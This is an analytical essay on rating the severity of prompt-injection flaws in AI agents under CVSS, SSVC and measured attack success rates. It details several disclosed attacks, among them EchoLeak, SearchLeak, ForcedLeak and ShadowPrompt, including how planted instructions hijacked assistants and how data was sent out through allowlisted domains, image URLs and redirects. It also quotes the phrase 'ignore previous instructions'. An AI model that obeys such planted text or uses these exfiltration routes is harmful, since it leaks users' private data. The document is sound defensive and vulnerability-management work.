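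Stephens argues in *Vulnerability Prioritization Is Broken* that this problem was tolerable while chaining flaws took skill and time. An AI agent can now list small weaknesses and test combinations with little effort. Better data on individual flaws would not solve the problem, because CVSS, the KEV catalogue and EPSS (which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days) all treat each flaw separately. Stephens would rank flaws by whether a tester can exploit them in the organisation's own systems and by how they connect. HackerOne sells a service of this kind, which is a reason to be cautious about the remedy, though not about the example.

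The theft of the reset code is a similar chain of three links: the page, the model, and the operator's generous permissions. A security team might rate each link as minor on its own.

Stephens's remedy would work for the company wiki whose AI assistant can read staff mail, because one team could see every link in the chain. With the public shop, however, the links are split between organisations. The shop's flaw is in one organisation's queue, the model's tendency to follow instructions on the page is in the agent maker's, and the mailbox permission is controlled by an operator who may have no queue at all. SSVC has the same gap. CISA lets an analyst consider chains when deciding whether an attack is automatable, but in its example both flaws affect the same product.

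### Objections to deciding without a score

A decision tree still requires judgement, but at a different point. CERT/CC accepts that, for the same combination of values, one team may schedule a repair while another does it out of cycle, as long as each documents its choice and applies it consistently. This flexibility is useful within an organisation but doesn't help outsiders. If the shop announced that its decision was Track, an agent operator would learn about the shop's priorities but not about the effect on the mailbox. A CVSS 4.0 vector can at least record a high loss in subsequent systems. Stephens, too, values CVSS as a shared language for describing flaws and objects only to using it to decide what to fix first.

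The values behind a decision are also hard to obtain. CISA says it publishes three of the directive's four answers for every CVE entry, so agencies need to work out only exposure. But VulnCheck puts the coverage at 45.8 per cent, and *SSVC just got teeth. Half the decision was never in the CVE* (Verma and Hindman, 2026) also puts it at under half. Tenable analysed more than 154,000 entries that CISA had assessed and found that 61 per cent of the actively exploited flaws were not automatable, so an organisation that repaired only automatable flaws would leave most of the exploited ones open. The directive partly guards against this by setting a deadline of 14 days or less for any flaw in the KEV catalogue, but that protection begins only after attackers have exploited the flaw. VulnCheck, Tenable and Verma and Hindman's employer, Securin, all sell products that help fill such gaps.

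Many contracts and payment tables need a number. A bug bounty programme cannot easily base a researcher's payment on what each of the affected company's customers decides to do, and both sides of a contract must understand a repair deadline in the same way. But the number need not be a severity score. FedRAMP (2026) has given cloud providers until 7 December 2026 to adopt rules that match CISA's directive. Under these rules, a provider and an auditor can check exposure, exploitation, automation and impact instead. Bounties are harder to change in this way, because exposure and mission depend on customers the researcher may never meet.

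The most serious difficulty for AI agents is that evidence of exploitation arrives late. A flaw can reach Act in CISA's tree only if there are credible reports of real attacks, and it can enter the KEV catalogue only if it has a CVE identifier. The prompt injection flaw in Browser Use never received one. The theft from the mailbox would also leave little to report, since the user and the shop may both notice nothing wrong. CISA's tree has no value for "unknown", so the assessor has to choose the most reasonable assumption from past events, which CISA admits requires reliable historical evidence. There is little such evidence for a new kind of attack, and an assessor who finds no reports will probably record "none". Operators can reduce the problem by treating planted instructions as a public proof of concept from the start, as OWASP does by default in the AIVSS formula.

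## What a flaw on a trusted page adds

The third view assumes that an attacker could do just as well by publishing the same paragraph on their own domain. The shop's result depends on whether that is true, both when it scores its review page and when it uses a decision tree. Judging by five attacks that researchers disclosed in 2025 and 2026, the assumption mostly holds for getting instructions to an agent, since an ordinary web page or email is often enough. It is much weaker for getting stolen data out, because some agents can send data only to approved addresses, and the attacker then needs a weakness at one of them.

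### Possible advantages over an attacker's own page

A flawed page on a trusted site could help an attacker in four ways:

- **A place on an allowlist:** the agent's software may accept instructions from the site, or send data to it, when it would refuse an unknown domain.
- **The user's logged-in session:** a link or script on the site may act inside an account that the user has already opened.
- **Visits that agents already make:** shopping agents go to well-known shops anyway, while an attacker has to attract them to a new domain.
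- **Credibility with the model:** a model might be more inclined to follow text on a familiar shop's page than the same text on an unfamiliar site.

The user's session is often less of an advantage to an attacker than it seems, because many browser agents stay logged in to the user's accounts whatever page they are reading. ThaiCERT's *Chrome Extension “Claude” Poses Security Risks* (2026) relays a warning from the security firm Zenity that Anthropic's extension stays logged in and acts under the user's identity in services such as Google Drive and Slack. Instructions on an attacker's own page could also direct such an agent into the user's accounts. None of the five attacks depended on the model trusting one website more than another, so they don't show whether instructions are more credible to the model when they appear on a trusted page.

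In the blog post *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison (2025) lists three ingredients for this kind of theft: access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a means of sending the data out. The agent provides the access. A flawed page can provide either of the other two, but attackers usually have many more places to put text than approved addresses where they can receive data.

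### Attacks that any page could have started

Tenable (2025) led ChatGPT to planted instructions through web search, without needing a flaw on anyone else's website. The researchers put the instructions on small websites they had built about obscure subjects, including a team called LLM Ninjas, and waited for the search index to pick them up. An ordinary question about the subject then led ChatGPT to the instructions.

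An attacker's own site has the advantage that it can show the planted text only to an AI's crawler, whereas a review planted on the shop's site is visible to every shopper and to the shop's moderators. Tenable's researchers recognised ChatGPT's crawler by the details it sent with each request, so their server gave it the planted text and showed everyone else a harmless page.

According to Hackread's *New ChatGPT Vulnerabilities Let Hackers Steal Data, Hijack Memory*, a stranger's comment on a blog could also take control when a user asked ChatGPT to summarise the blog. Tenable called the potential reach "tremendous" because attackers could post on popular blogs and news sites. The researchers had chosen obscure subjects so that their own sites would come up, but an attacker with a new domain would find it harder than one using an established page to reach everyone who asks about rucksacks.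 No CVSS base metric counts visitors, however, so wider reach would not raise the shop's base score. The blogs also had nothing to repair, since they exist partly to show readers' comments.

Two attacks on business software began without the agent visiting a website. One, EchoLeak, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats. Ravia (2025) explained in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that the attacker only had to send an email, from any address. The researchers wrote one long email made to look like a guide to several staff topics, so Copilot retrieved it for a range of questions. Microsoft's filter for planted instructions missed the email because the text seemed to address the employee and never mentioned AI.

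ForcedLeak affected Agentforce, Salesforce's system of agents for sales and customer service. The attacker typed instructions into a web form for sales enquiries, as Willison noted in *ForcedLeak* (2025). When an employee asked the agent about the enquiry, the agent carried out those instructions.

These cases support the third view, which is that a page should keep its score for human readers if it only gives an attacker somewhere to write. The shop's review page would therefore stay at 3.5.

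### Attacks that needed a flaw on a trusted site

SearchLeak, another attack on Copilot, would not have worked from an attacker's page alone. According to Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), the victim only had to click a link to Microsoft's own site. The attack then exploited three weaknesses:

1. The link contained a search query, which Copilot treated as a request from the user. It searched the user's mailbox and put what it found, such as the subject line of a message with a security code, into the address of an image in its answer.
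2. Microsoft's software turned such images into harmless text, but only after Copilot had finished the answer. The user's browser requested the image while the answer was still appearing.
3. The site had a content security policy, a list of the domains from which a browser may load images and other material. The policy blocked the attacker's domain but allowed Bing's. Bing's image search fetches pictures from any address it receives, so the browser contacted Bing, and Bing's server contacted the attacker with the stolen text in the address.

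The attacker could reach whatever the user could open through Copilot, including mail, calendars and shared files. Varonis found that the attack needed all three weaknesses. An attacker could have put the link on their own page, but the attack would still have depended on Microsoft's search page, which ran in the user's session and passed the text to Copilot as the user's request.

The web weaknesses would look minor on their own. A link that starts a search is a common convenience, and Bing's fetching function gives an attacker little by itself, because anyone can already visit the attacker's site. Both became useful to an attacker only because Copilot would follow the query's instructions and had access to the mailbox.

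Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* gives a high severity rating to a similar link, which made ChatGPT submit an attacker's prompt as soon as the user clicked. Varonis had already found such a link in the consumer version of Copilot. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that Microsoft learned of that flaw in August 2025 and patched it in January 2026.

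In all these cases the flawed page is part of the agent's own interface. The same company runs the page and the agent and knows what the agent can open, so FIRST's reason for leaving the mailbox out of the shop's score does not apply. The page's score should account for the data the agent can reach.

EchoLeak gives a rough idea of how much a trusted address helps an attacker. The researchers first made Copilot include a link to their own domain in its answer, with the stolen data in the URL. Copilot normally removed outside links but missed those written in a less common format. This version required no flaw on a trusted site, but the user had to click the link.

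To remove the need for a click, the researchers used an image, which the browser would request automatically. The content security policy blocked their domain, so they searched the approved sites for a way around it. The browser would not follow a redirect when it expected an image, so they needed a server that would fetch an outside address for them. SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, could do this, but only after the user accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A preview function in Teams, Microsoft's chat service, worked without any action by the user.

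Microsoft gave the finished attack a CVSS 3.1 score of 9.3. Changing user interaction from none to required, as in the version with the link, lowers the score to 8.2. By this measure the Teams function added 1.1 points, while the main human and agent scores for the shop's page differ by 5.2. Most of EchoLeak's severity came from what Copilot could read and from the fact that it would act on an outsider's email.

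Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, and customers had to do nothing (Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*, 2025). Reddy and Gujral mainly recommend defences that change the assistant and its settings, such as separating outside text from internal documents, limiting access according to where text came from, and tightening the content security policy.

### Weaknesses in the agent's own trust list

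In ForcedLeak, researchers from Noma Security registered an expired domain that Agentforce's content security policy still approved. They could then receive customer data, such as the email addresses of sales contacts, through an image in the agent's answer. The fault was in Salesforce's list of approved domains. No working website had a flaw, so there was no page to score.

Noma reported ForcedLeak on 28 July 2025 and Salesforce fixed it on 8 September, according to Nudge Security. Salesforce took back the domain and, as The Hacker News (2025) reported, began blocking its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. In August, Salesforce had announced that employees or customers would have to confirm certain actions by its agents, including password resets and order cancellations (*Security Advisories*, 2025). Those confirmations would probably not have stopped ForcedLeak, which only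 required the agent to read records and show an image.

ChatGPT checked links and images for safety before displaying them, but Tenable found that it always approved addresses at bing.com, which another company runs. Links in Bing's search results start at bing.com and forward the visitor to the listed site, which Tenable described as "essentially an open redirect as a service". An attacker whose site appeared in Bing could use one of these links to get private data past the check.

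Under the CVSS 3.1 formula, an ordinary open redirect scores 4.7 if it requires a click and causes only a low loss of integrity in the visitor's browser. A higher score for Bing's links would have helped little, because Bing uses them deliberately and Microsoft does not decide which addresses ChatGPT approves. OpenAI could instead check where a link finally leads. By November 2025, OpenAI had fixed some but not all of the seven flaws that Tenable reported, according to TechRadar's *Researchers claim ChatGPT has a whole host of worrying security flaws*.

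A broad list of approved domains can also stay in place after a vendor fixes a single flaw. The Copilot policy that Ravia published in 2025 had more than two dozen entries, including one that covered every subdomain of bing.com. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, but a year later SearchLeak sent data out through Bing. Attackers could use any approved domain in the same way if it has a function that fetches outside addresses, and the people who maintain that function may not know that an AI assistant's policy includes the domain.

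ShadowPrompt, an attack on Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome, combined an overly broad list of trusted sites with a flaw on one of their pages. Koi Security found that the extension accepted instructions from any subdomain of claude.ai. One of these subdomains hosted a CAPTCHA made by Arkose Labs, and an old version that was still online had a cross-site scripting flaw. A malicious website could load that version in an invisible frame, run a script there and pass an instruction to the extension.

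The extension then treated the instruction as if the user had typed it. Training a model to distrust text on web pages would have offered little protection, because this text did not arrive as part of a page. The extension had more than three million users, and Koi Security showed that an attacker could steal lasting access to a victim's Gmail, Google Drive and contacts. The victim only had to visit the malicious site.

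Koi Security gave no CVSS score. The flaw in the CAPTCHA would score 6.1 under CVSS 3.1, assuming the low losses that assessors often record for cross-site scripting. The whole attack would score 9.3 if the victim's visit counts as user interaction and the losses of confidentiality and integrity are both high. Arkose Labs had little reason to expect that a browser extension would act on instructions from its CAPTCHA, so 6.1 is fair for its component. The 9.3 should be assigned to the extension, because Anthropic wrote the rule that trusted every subdomain.

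Repairing the page still mattered, because an update to an agent protects only the users who install it. On 15 January 2026 Anthropic limited the extension to instructions from the exact address claude.ai. It closed the report on 27 January but reopened it two days later, because people with older versions were still at risk. Arkose Labs removed that risk by fixing its component on 19 February.

### Reviews and redirects on the shop's site

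In the rucksack example, the agent opens the attacker's address directly, so the shop only gives the attacker a place to write. If the operator restricts the agent to a list of approved shops, the agent can still read the paragraph but can no longer send the code to the attacker's domain. The attacker then needs a way to get the code out through an approved site.

An open redirect on the shop's site might be enough, depending on how the agent's software applies its list. ChatGPT's safety check approved Bing's links even though they led elsewhere, but the browser displaying Copilot's answer would not follow a redirect to load an image. A function that makes the shop's server fetch an outside address, perhaps to import product photos, could get around both safeguards. The attacker might not need a flaw if the agent can post the code in a public review.

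This suggests that a higher score is more justified for open redirects and unsafe fetching functions than for injected text. Attackers can plant instructions in many places, but approved addresses that will pass data to an outsider are much harder to find. In four of the five attacks, the data left through an approved address, though the five are not a representative sample because researchers tend to publish the most striking attacks.

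The shop usually cannot tell which agents have its domain on their lists, so it should raise the base score of a redirect only if it knows of one, such as its own shopping assistant. Operators are better placed to act because they can check whether the shop's pages forward visitors elsewhere before approving it, and can approve a few exact addresses instead of the whole domain. Anthropic made the same kind of change to its extension.

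If an allowlist keeps the agent off the attacker's own domain, a flaw that lets strangers write on a page with no reviews or comments gives the attacker a new way to reach the agent. The flaw adds less on a review page, where strangers can already write, though it may help the attacker hide the text from shoppers.

### Different scores for the same flaw

The published scores are a poor measure of how much a trusted page adds to severity, because assessors disagree about how severe the attacks are as a whole. The table's ratings for the web weaknesses are estimates of how severe each would be without an agent.

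| Attack | Web weakness | Rating without an agent | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | A Teams function fetches outside addresses | Low or none | 9.3 from Microsoft, 7.5 from NVD |
| SearchLeak | A search link starts Copilot, and Bing fetches outside addresses | Low or none | 6.5 from Microsoft, 7.5 from NVD |
| ForcedLeak | An approved domain has expired | None | 9.4 from Noma |
| ChatGPT and Bing | Search links forward visitors to other sites | 4.7 (medium) | High from Tenable for the related prompt link |
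| ShadowPrompt | An old CAPTCHA allows cross-site scripting | 6.1 (medium) | None from Koi Security |

The EchoLeak record in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, includes official assessments from Microsoft and NVD. Microsoft recorded a changed scope and a low loss of integrity, while NVD recorded an unchanged scope and no loss of integrity. Changing the scope alone would raise NVD's score from 7.5 to 8.6, so much of the gap between the two scores comes from the familiar question of whether the harm crosses into another system.

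Both bodies scored the flaw as requiring no user interaction, although an employee had to ask Copilot a question before it would retrieve the email. The employee did nothing unusual, but FIRST's wording about a "user-initiated process" could support scoring the flaw as requiring interaction. CVSS 4.0 would let an assessor record the interaction as passive, which would distinguish an ordinary question from a click on an attacker's link.

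Microsoft and NVD disagree about SearchLeak only on whether the victim's click counts as required user interaction. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists user interaction as required and gives a score of 6.5. The change history in *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) shows that NVD added its own assessment on 8 June, with no user interaction required and a score of 7.5. Microsoft's value fits FIRST's definition better, because the attack cannot start until the victim clicks.

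Microsoft's two assessments are also hard to reconcile. Both attacks made Copilot gather private data and leak it through the address of an image, yet Microsoft recorded a changed scope and a loss of integrity only for EchoLeak. With those values, SearchLeak would score 8.2, so the click accounts for only 1.1 of the 2.8 points between the two scores Microsoft gave.

Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical on its separate severity scale, even though 6.5 is only a medium score under CVSS. Press reports disagreed about the scores. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* said Microsoft had rated the flaw 10 out of 10. The Next Web reported that NVD's entry showed 6.5, which conflicts with the change history. The Hacker News gave both official scores correctly.

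ForcedLeak has no second official assessment to compare. Salesforce's public list of advisories up to early October 2025 contained no CVE identifier or score for it. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that the finder's own rating began at 9.1 and later rose to 9.4.

SSVC did not remove the inconsistency. CISA rated EchoLeak as automatable with total technical impact, but according to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-42824*, it rated SearchLeak as not automatable with partial impact. The required click may explain the automation rating but not the partial impact, since SearchLeak could also expose mail and files the user could open. Microsoft had already fixed both flaws, so the difference did not affect any customer's deadline.

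## How to score an attack that works only some of the time

None of the scores for EchoLeak, SearchLeak or the other attacks includes how often the attack works. This hardly matters for an ordinary web flaw, because a script planted on a page runs in nearly every browser that loads it. But a planted instruction may take over an agent on one visit and fail on the next, because a model's output is partly random and users' requests differ.

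A model update can also suddenly change an attack's success rate, whereas a CVSS base score is supposed to describe qualities of a flaw that stay constant over time. In browser tests that Anthropic published in July 2026, with extra safeguards switched off, attacks succeeded 31.5 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.70 per cent against its successor, Opus 5.

### Attack complexity and attack requirements

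Attack complexity is one of two CVSS 4.0 metrics that could reflect an attack that often fails. It is high if the attacker must get around a built-in defence, such as the random arrangement of a program's memory, but FIRST does not count the time or number of attempts an attack takes.

The Attack Requirements metric covers conditions that aren't security measures, such as a race condition the attacker may need many tries to win. Unless the attacker can overcome these conditions, the attack "may succeed only occasionally or not succeed at all".

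Attacking an agent trained to resist injection seems to warrant both high attack complexity and attack requirements set to "present". The training is a security measure, and an attacker has to word the text to get past it, which suggests high attack complexity. Nagaraja and Bahsi also chose high attack complexity when they scored prompt filters. Whether the attack works still varies between visits, depending on the user's request, the rest of the page and chance. This resembles a race condition, which suggests setting attack requirements to "present".

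High attack complexity suits the general weakness, though imperfectly. FIRST says that an attack facing high complexity will always fail unless the attacker acts to overcome the defence, whereas a trained model may occasionally follow a crude instruction. Low complexity means that the attacker can expect repeatable success without adapting the attack to each target, so low is the better value for a particular finding if somebody publishes a paragraph that reliably works against every copy of an agent.

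For an agent with no training against injection, attack complexity would be low. Attack requirements would depend on how often the attack works, because FIRST reserves "none" for attacks that succeed in "all or most instances". If "most" means more than half, attacks on only some of the web agents that Wang and colleagues tested would score "none", because their success rates ranged from 42 to 69 per cent.

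The shop's page is simpler to score because the shop stores and displays the attacker's paragraph every time. FIRST assesses attack complexity and attack requirements for the system that contains the flaw, so the page scores "low" on the first and "none" on the second, however well the visiting agents resist. This is another reason to leave the mailbox out of the page's score, since an assessor who included it would record the full loss with nowhere to record that the theft often fails.

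### What a better defence does to the score

CVSS 3.1 covers both kinds of obstacle under attack complexity because it has no separate metric for attack requirements. Changing attack complexity from low to high reduces its weight from 0.77 to 0.44. In the example where the agent leaks the code and the attacker takes over an account, exploitability falls from 2.27 to 1.30 and the score from 8.7 to 7.7. If the leaked code is the only harm, the score falls from 6.8 to 5.8.

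Recording high complexity lowers the score by about one point, whether the defence stops half of all attacks or 999 in 1,000. The difference between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 would not change the score, because both models had some training against injection. Version 4.0 has a similar limit. It groups the two metrics when it calculates the score, so marking both lowers the score little or no further than marking one.

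An agent maker could publish a new base score for each version of its product, as FIRST allows. That works for software with version numbers, but a company that hosts its own model can change it without users noticing. An operator that adds its own filter should record it in the environmental metrics, where FIRST puts defences specific to one deployment.

### Many visits to one page

A low success rate protects a single visitor much better than it protects a page's visitors as a group. If an attack succeeds on each visit with probability p, and visits are independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once in n visits is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

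| Success rate per visit | 10 visits | 100 visits | 500 visits | 5,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

The attacker writes the review once, and each visit to the shop's page is another attempt. If the attack works 1 per cent of the time, the attacker needs 69 visits for an even chance of at least one theft. A single user can also face many attempts. If an agent checks the rucksack's price every night for a year and the attack works 0.1 per cent of the time, it has a 31 per cent chance of working on that agent at least once.

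This supports lowering the score only modestly when an attack is unreliable, as CVSS does. But it does not justify a higher score for a popular shop, because FIRST treats the number of customers affected as outside the scope of CVSS.

The weak assumption is that visits are independent. If 500 visitors use the same model, a wording that fools one agent will probably fool many of the others, and one that fails once may fail every time. Suppose, as an extreme case, that one wording in a hundred always works and the rest never do. An attacker who picks one at random has a 1 per cent chance of robbing all 500 visitors and otherwise robs none. If each visit instead had an independent 1 per cent chance of theft, the attacker would have a 99.3 per cent chance of robbing at least one visitor. The average is five thefts in both cases.

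Successful attacks were clustered in a few scenarios in Anthropic's July browser test, which gave the attacker ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. Against Opus 5, 3.70 per cent of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had independently had that chance of success, about 40 scenarios (31 per cent) would have had at least one success. Only 11 did, with an average of more than four successes each.

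Older figures show the same pattern. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks got past Opus 4.5 4.7 per cent of the time on the first attempt, 33.6 per cent within ten attempts and 63 per cent within 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be 38 per cent within ten and 99 per cent within 100.

Clustering may not help the shop's visitors, because an attacker can copy the review page, try different paragraphs on the same agent using their own mailbox, and post only one that works. That paragraph's success rate could be far higher than the average in a published test. Clustering also means that a single update to the agent could stop the attack for everyone.

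### An early test on security tools

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, studied agents that look for flaws in other people's servers. In the simplest version of the attack, the agent read a page from a hostile server containing a note addressed to "the system", with a report of a vulnerability and an instruction to run an encoded command. The command would have given the attacker control of the machine running the agent. It took the agent under 20 seconds to reach the point of running the command, where the researchers stopped it.

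All 14 variants of the attack succeeded against unprotected agents. Some used other encodings, while others had the agent reveal passwords and keys stored on its machine or write the attack program itself. The software already labelled server responses as data, but Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning found that the label could make the model more likely to trust the text. They added four layers of defence, which stopped every variant, delayed responses by less than 12 milliseconds and raised false alarms less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

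The agents were unusually easy to fool because security testing routinely involves decoding suspicious text and running commands. A shopping agent has much less reason to do either. Under CVSS 4.0, a success rate of 100 per cent would call for an Attack Requirements value of "None". Attack Complexity would still be debatable, since some of the encodings were meant to evade filters.

### Success rates in 2026

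Models have since become much better at resisting known attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, includes results from a benchmark run by the security firm Gray Swan, which built it with the UK's AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and model developers. The benchmark used 1,804 attacks from public competitions in 37 scenarios covering coding, tool use and control of a computer through its screen. An attacker had a 0.1 per cent chance of success against Fable 5.1 on the first attempt and a 1.0 per cent chance within 15 attempts.

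The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2 per cent within 15 attempts, and most others were between 24 and 53 per cent. The comparison is inexact because Gray Swan tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may have had additional safeguards. Still, the chance that a planted paragraph succeeds clearly varies widely with the AI agent that reads it.

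OpenAI's results are harder to compare. In OpenAI's tests with an automated attacker, GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13 per cent for resistance to indirect injection and GPT-6 Luna scored 95.80 per cent. 鲍 reported these figures in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*; they come from OpenAI's safety report *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), dated 7 October. If the scores count single attempts, about 3 to 4 per cent of attacks succeeded.

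The attack success rate depends heavily on the test, even for the same model. The table gives Anthropic's July and September results for Opus 5 with extended reasoning on.

| Test of Opus 5 | Without extra safeguards | With extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, first attempt, July | 0.2% | Not tested |
| Gray Swan benchmark, first attempt, September | 0.4% | Not tested |
| Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts, July | 2.0% | Not tested |
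| Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts, September | 4.8% | Not tested |
| Browser, 129 scenarios, July | 3.70% | 0% |
| Browser, 110 scenarios, September | 2.09% | 0% |
| Coding, automated attacker, July | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Coding, same attacker, September | 2.68% | 0.39% |
| Coding, stronger attacker, September | 90.93% | 18.21% |

The Gray Swan rates roughly doubled between July and September after the firm added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The coding rate rose almost fivefold with the same attacker and the same 40 scenarios. In the September test, a separate safety filter could pass requests to the older Opus 4.8, as it does in Anthropic's products, and this probably explains most of the rise. Opus 4.8 answered 57 per cent of the requests that received a valid response.

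These handovers also make it harder to give an agent a single success rate. In the September browser test, 29 attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded, 21 of them after a handover to an older model. A user who chose Fable 5.1 would not necessarily have had its protection.

The last row of the table shows the difference between static and adaptive tests. A static test repeats a fixed set of attacks, while an adaptive attacker changes the text in response to what the model does. Gray Swan trained the stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. That attacker succeeded at least once in all 40 coding scenarios against Opus 5, even when software checked incoming text for injections. Fable 5.1 did better, with attack success rates of 56.87 per cent without that software and 12.80 per cent with it.

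Anthropic considers this test much harsher than real conditions. The test's attacker trained on the same scenarios used in the test and had 200 attempts at each, whereas a real attacker does not know exactly how the target has set up the agent and risks detection by trying repeatedly. The shop's attacker is somewhere in between, because they can rehearse on a copy of the page without alerting anyone but cannot know what each user will ask or what else is in the mailbox.

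FIRST's rules support using the figures from adaptive attacks, because they require assessors to assume that the attacker has advanced knowledge of the target, including its default defences. A low success rate for old attacks is therefore weak evidence about the reasonable worst case, even for the defence that stopped all 14 variants in 2025.

An attack that never succeeded in the browser tests could also still succeed occasionally in use. No attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios when Opus 5 ran with Anthropic's strongest safeguards, known as auto mode, which checks incoming text and separately blocks dangerous actions. The Decoder suggested on this basis that Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection. But a defence that fails once in 1,000 visits would have more than a one-in-four chance of stopping all of 1,290 independent attempts, ten per scenario. At that failure rate, 500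 visits to the shop's page would have a 39 per cent chance of at least one theft. The test result is even weaker evidence because ten attempts in one scenario reveal less than attempts in ten different scenarios.

In the September version, Anthropic's testers also developed the attacks against the older Opus 4.7 and reused them on newer models without adapting them to auto mode. The safeguards reduced successful attacks on all four models in that test to zero or close to it, which is strong evidence that they stop attacks written for a different target.

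All these rates go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the company's September figures are already for an earlier version. Newer or more capable models are not always more resistant. In the July browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded 29.7 per cent of the time against Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, and 0.93 per cent of the time against the smaller Sonnet 5.

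### Planted instructions on the live web

Success rates don't measure how often agents encounter an attack. Google searched for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the archive collects two to three billion pages a month, and the search covered static sites such as blogs and forums, including their comment sections, but not social media. According to SecurityWeek, Google looked for known injection phrases, then used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false alarms.

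Most of the prompt injections Google found were crude. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's researchers, who described mainly individual site owners who seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks. Some pages told AI assistants to delete every file on the user's machine, but Google thought such simple instructions were unlikely to work. Malicious cases rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026.

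An academic search of 1.2 billion web addresses also found that planted instructions are widespread. It started from 3,963 known phrases, including "ignore previous instructions" and thousands of generated variants. trackr.live quotes the researchers as warning that this method can miss disguised or non-English text and that Common Crawl may under-represent pages behind a login, so they regard their result as a lower bound.

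Both searches find amateurs more easily than careful attackers. A review that politely asks shoppers to check their latest email contains none of the usual phrases. A search of archived pages would also have missed the text that Tenable's researchers planted, because they showed it only to ChatGPT's crawler.

The findings have little effect on a CVSS score, because the threat metric is already scored by default as if attackers are using the flaw. They matter more for SSVC, but finding an instruction on a page does not show that any agent obeyed it.

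### Publishing a success rate beside the score

Nobody seems to have formally proposed printing a success rate next to a CVSS score. VentureBeat came close when it welcomed Anthropic's February 2026 results for Opus 4.6 as a way to measure a previously unquantified risk. It stressed how much the success rate varied by setting. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model controlled a computer through its screen, 17.8 per cent of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6 per cent succeeded within 200 attempts. With safeguards, the rate within 200 attempts was still 57.1 per cent.

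Multiplying the severity score by the success rate would be a mistake. If a theft scores 8.7 and works on 1 per cent of visits, its score would drop to 0.09, even though an attacker with 500 independent visits would almost certainly steal something. CVSS scores only rank flaws, so a fraction of a score has no clear meaning. AIVSS instead treats unpredictability as a reason to raise the score.

Reporting the success rate as a separate figure avoids both problems, and EPSS is a precedent for publishing a probability alongside severity. In CVSS 4.0, the figure could be a supplemental metric. These metrics give readers extra information without changing the score, and each organisation decides how much weight to give them. No existing supplemental metric records a success rate, so FIRST or the author of an extension would have to define one.

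The definition would need to be strict, because the Opus 5 results range from 0 to 90.93 per cent, depending on the test and the safeguards. A useful entry would give at least:

- the version of the agent and the date of the test
- the task and the safeguards that were switched on
- whether the attacker could adapt the text to the agent
- the number of scenarios, attempts and successes

Counts are more useful than a percentage alone. "No successes in 1,290 attempts across 129 scenarios" helps an operator judge how much weight to give a zero success rate, and "48 successes in 11 scenarios" shows clustering that "3.70 per cent" does not. Bug bounty programmes need similar detail when they decide how often a reported attack must work to qualify for payment.

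The agent maker should publish this figure, since it can test each version and has the logs to explain the failures. The shop could test a few popular agents on its review page, but it would not know which versions its visitors use or what safeguards they have. The shop's advisory could instead state that the flaw lets strangers give instructions to visiting agents, and operators could look up how often their own agent follows them.

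## What bug bounty programmes accept and pay for

OpenAI pays for a report of a hijacked agent only if the attack works at least half the time. OpenAI (2026) set this threshold in March, when it opened a bounty for safety problems alongside its older one for security flaws. Google and Microsoft also reward reports of attacks that turn an AI agent against its user, but each defines a valid finding differently. A shop whose web page carried the attack might pay nothing for the same report. These rules affect which flaws are found, because outside researchers tend to look for flaws that earn a bounty.

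### What agent makers pay for

Google launched a separate reward programme for its AI products in 2025, and press reports differed on whether it covers prompt injection. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, prompt injections are out of scope, as are jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules). But heise's German report, *Google*, lists among the qualifying flaws injections that the victim cannot see and that change the victim's account. Google employees Kotheimer and Di Bartolo confirm in a poster for the DEF CON 34 hacking conference, *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, that the programme covers data theft and rogue actions caused by indirect prompt injection. Google therefore seems to exclude only injections that change what a model writes and do no further harm. It told researchers that a reward programme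 is the wrong format for "content-related issues", which users can report inside each product.

The reward depends on the harm and the product. A flaw that lets an attacker change a victim's account or data earns up to $20,000 in a flagship product, such as Gemini or Search, and up to $15,000 in a standard one, such as AI Studio. A flaw that leaks sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in either. heise gives a maximum of $30,000 for particularly dangerous exploits.

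Google set separate bounty terms for Chrome's built-in agent, offering up to $20,000 for breaching its security boundaries (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*). The Hacker News (2025) lists three qualifying results: a rogue action without confirmation, a leak that the user had no real chance to stop, and the bypass of a safeguard that should have prevented the attack.

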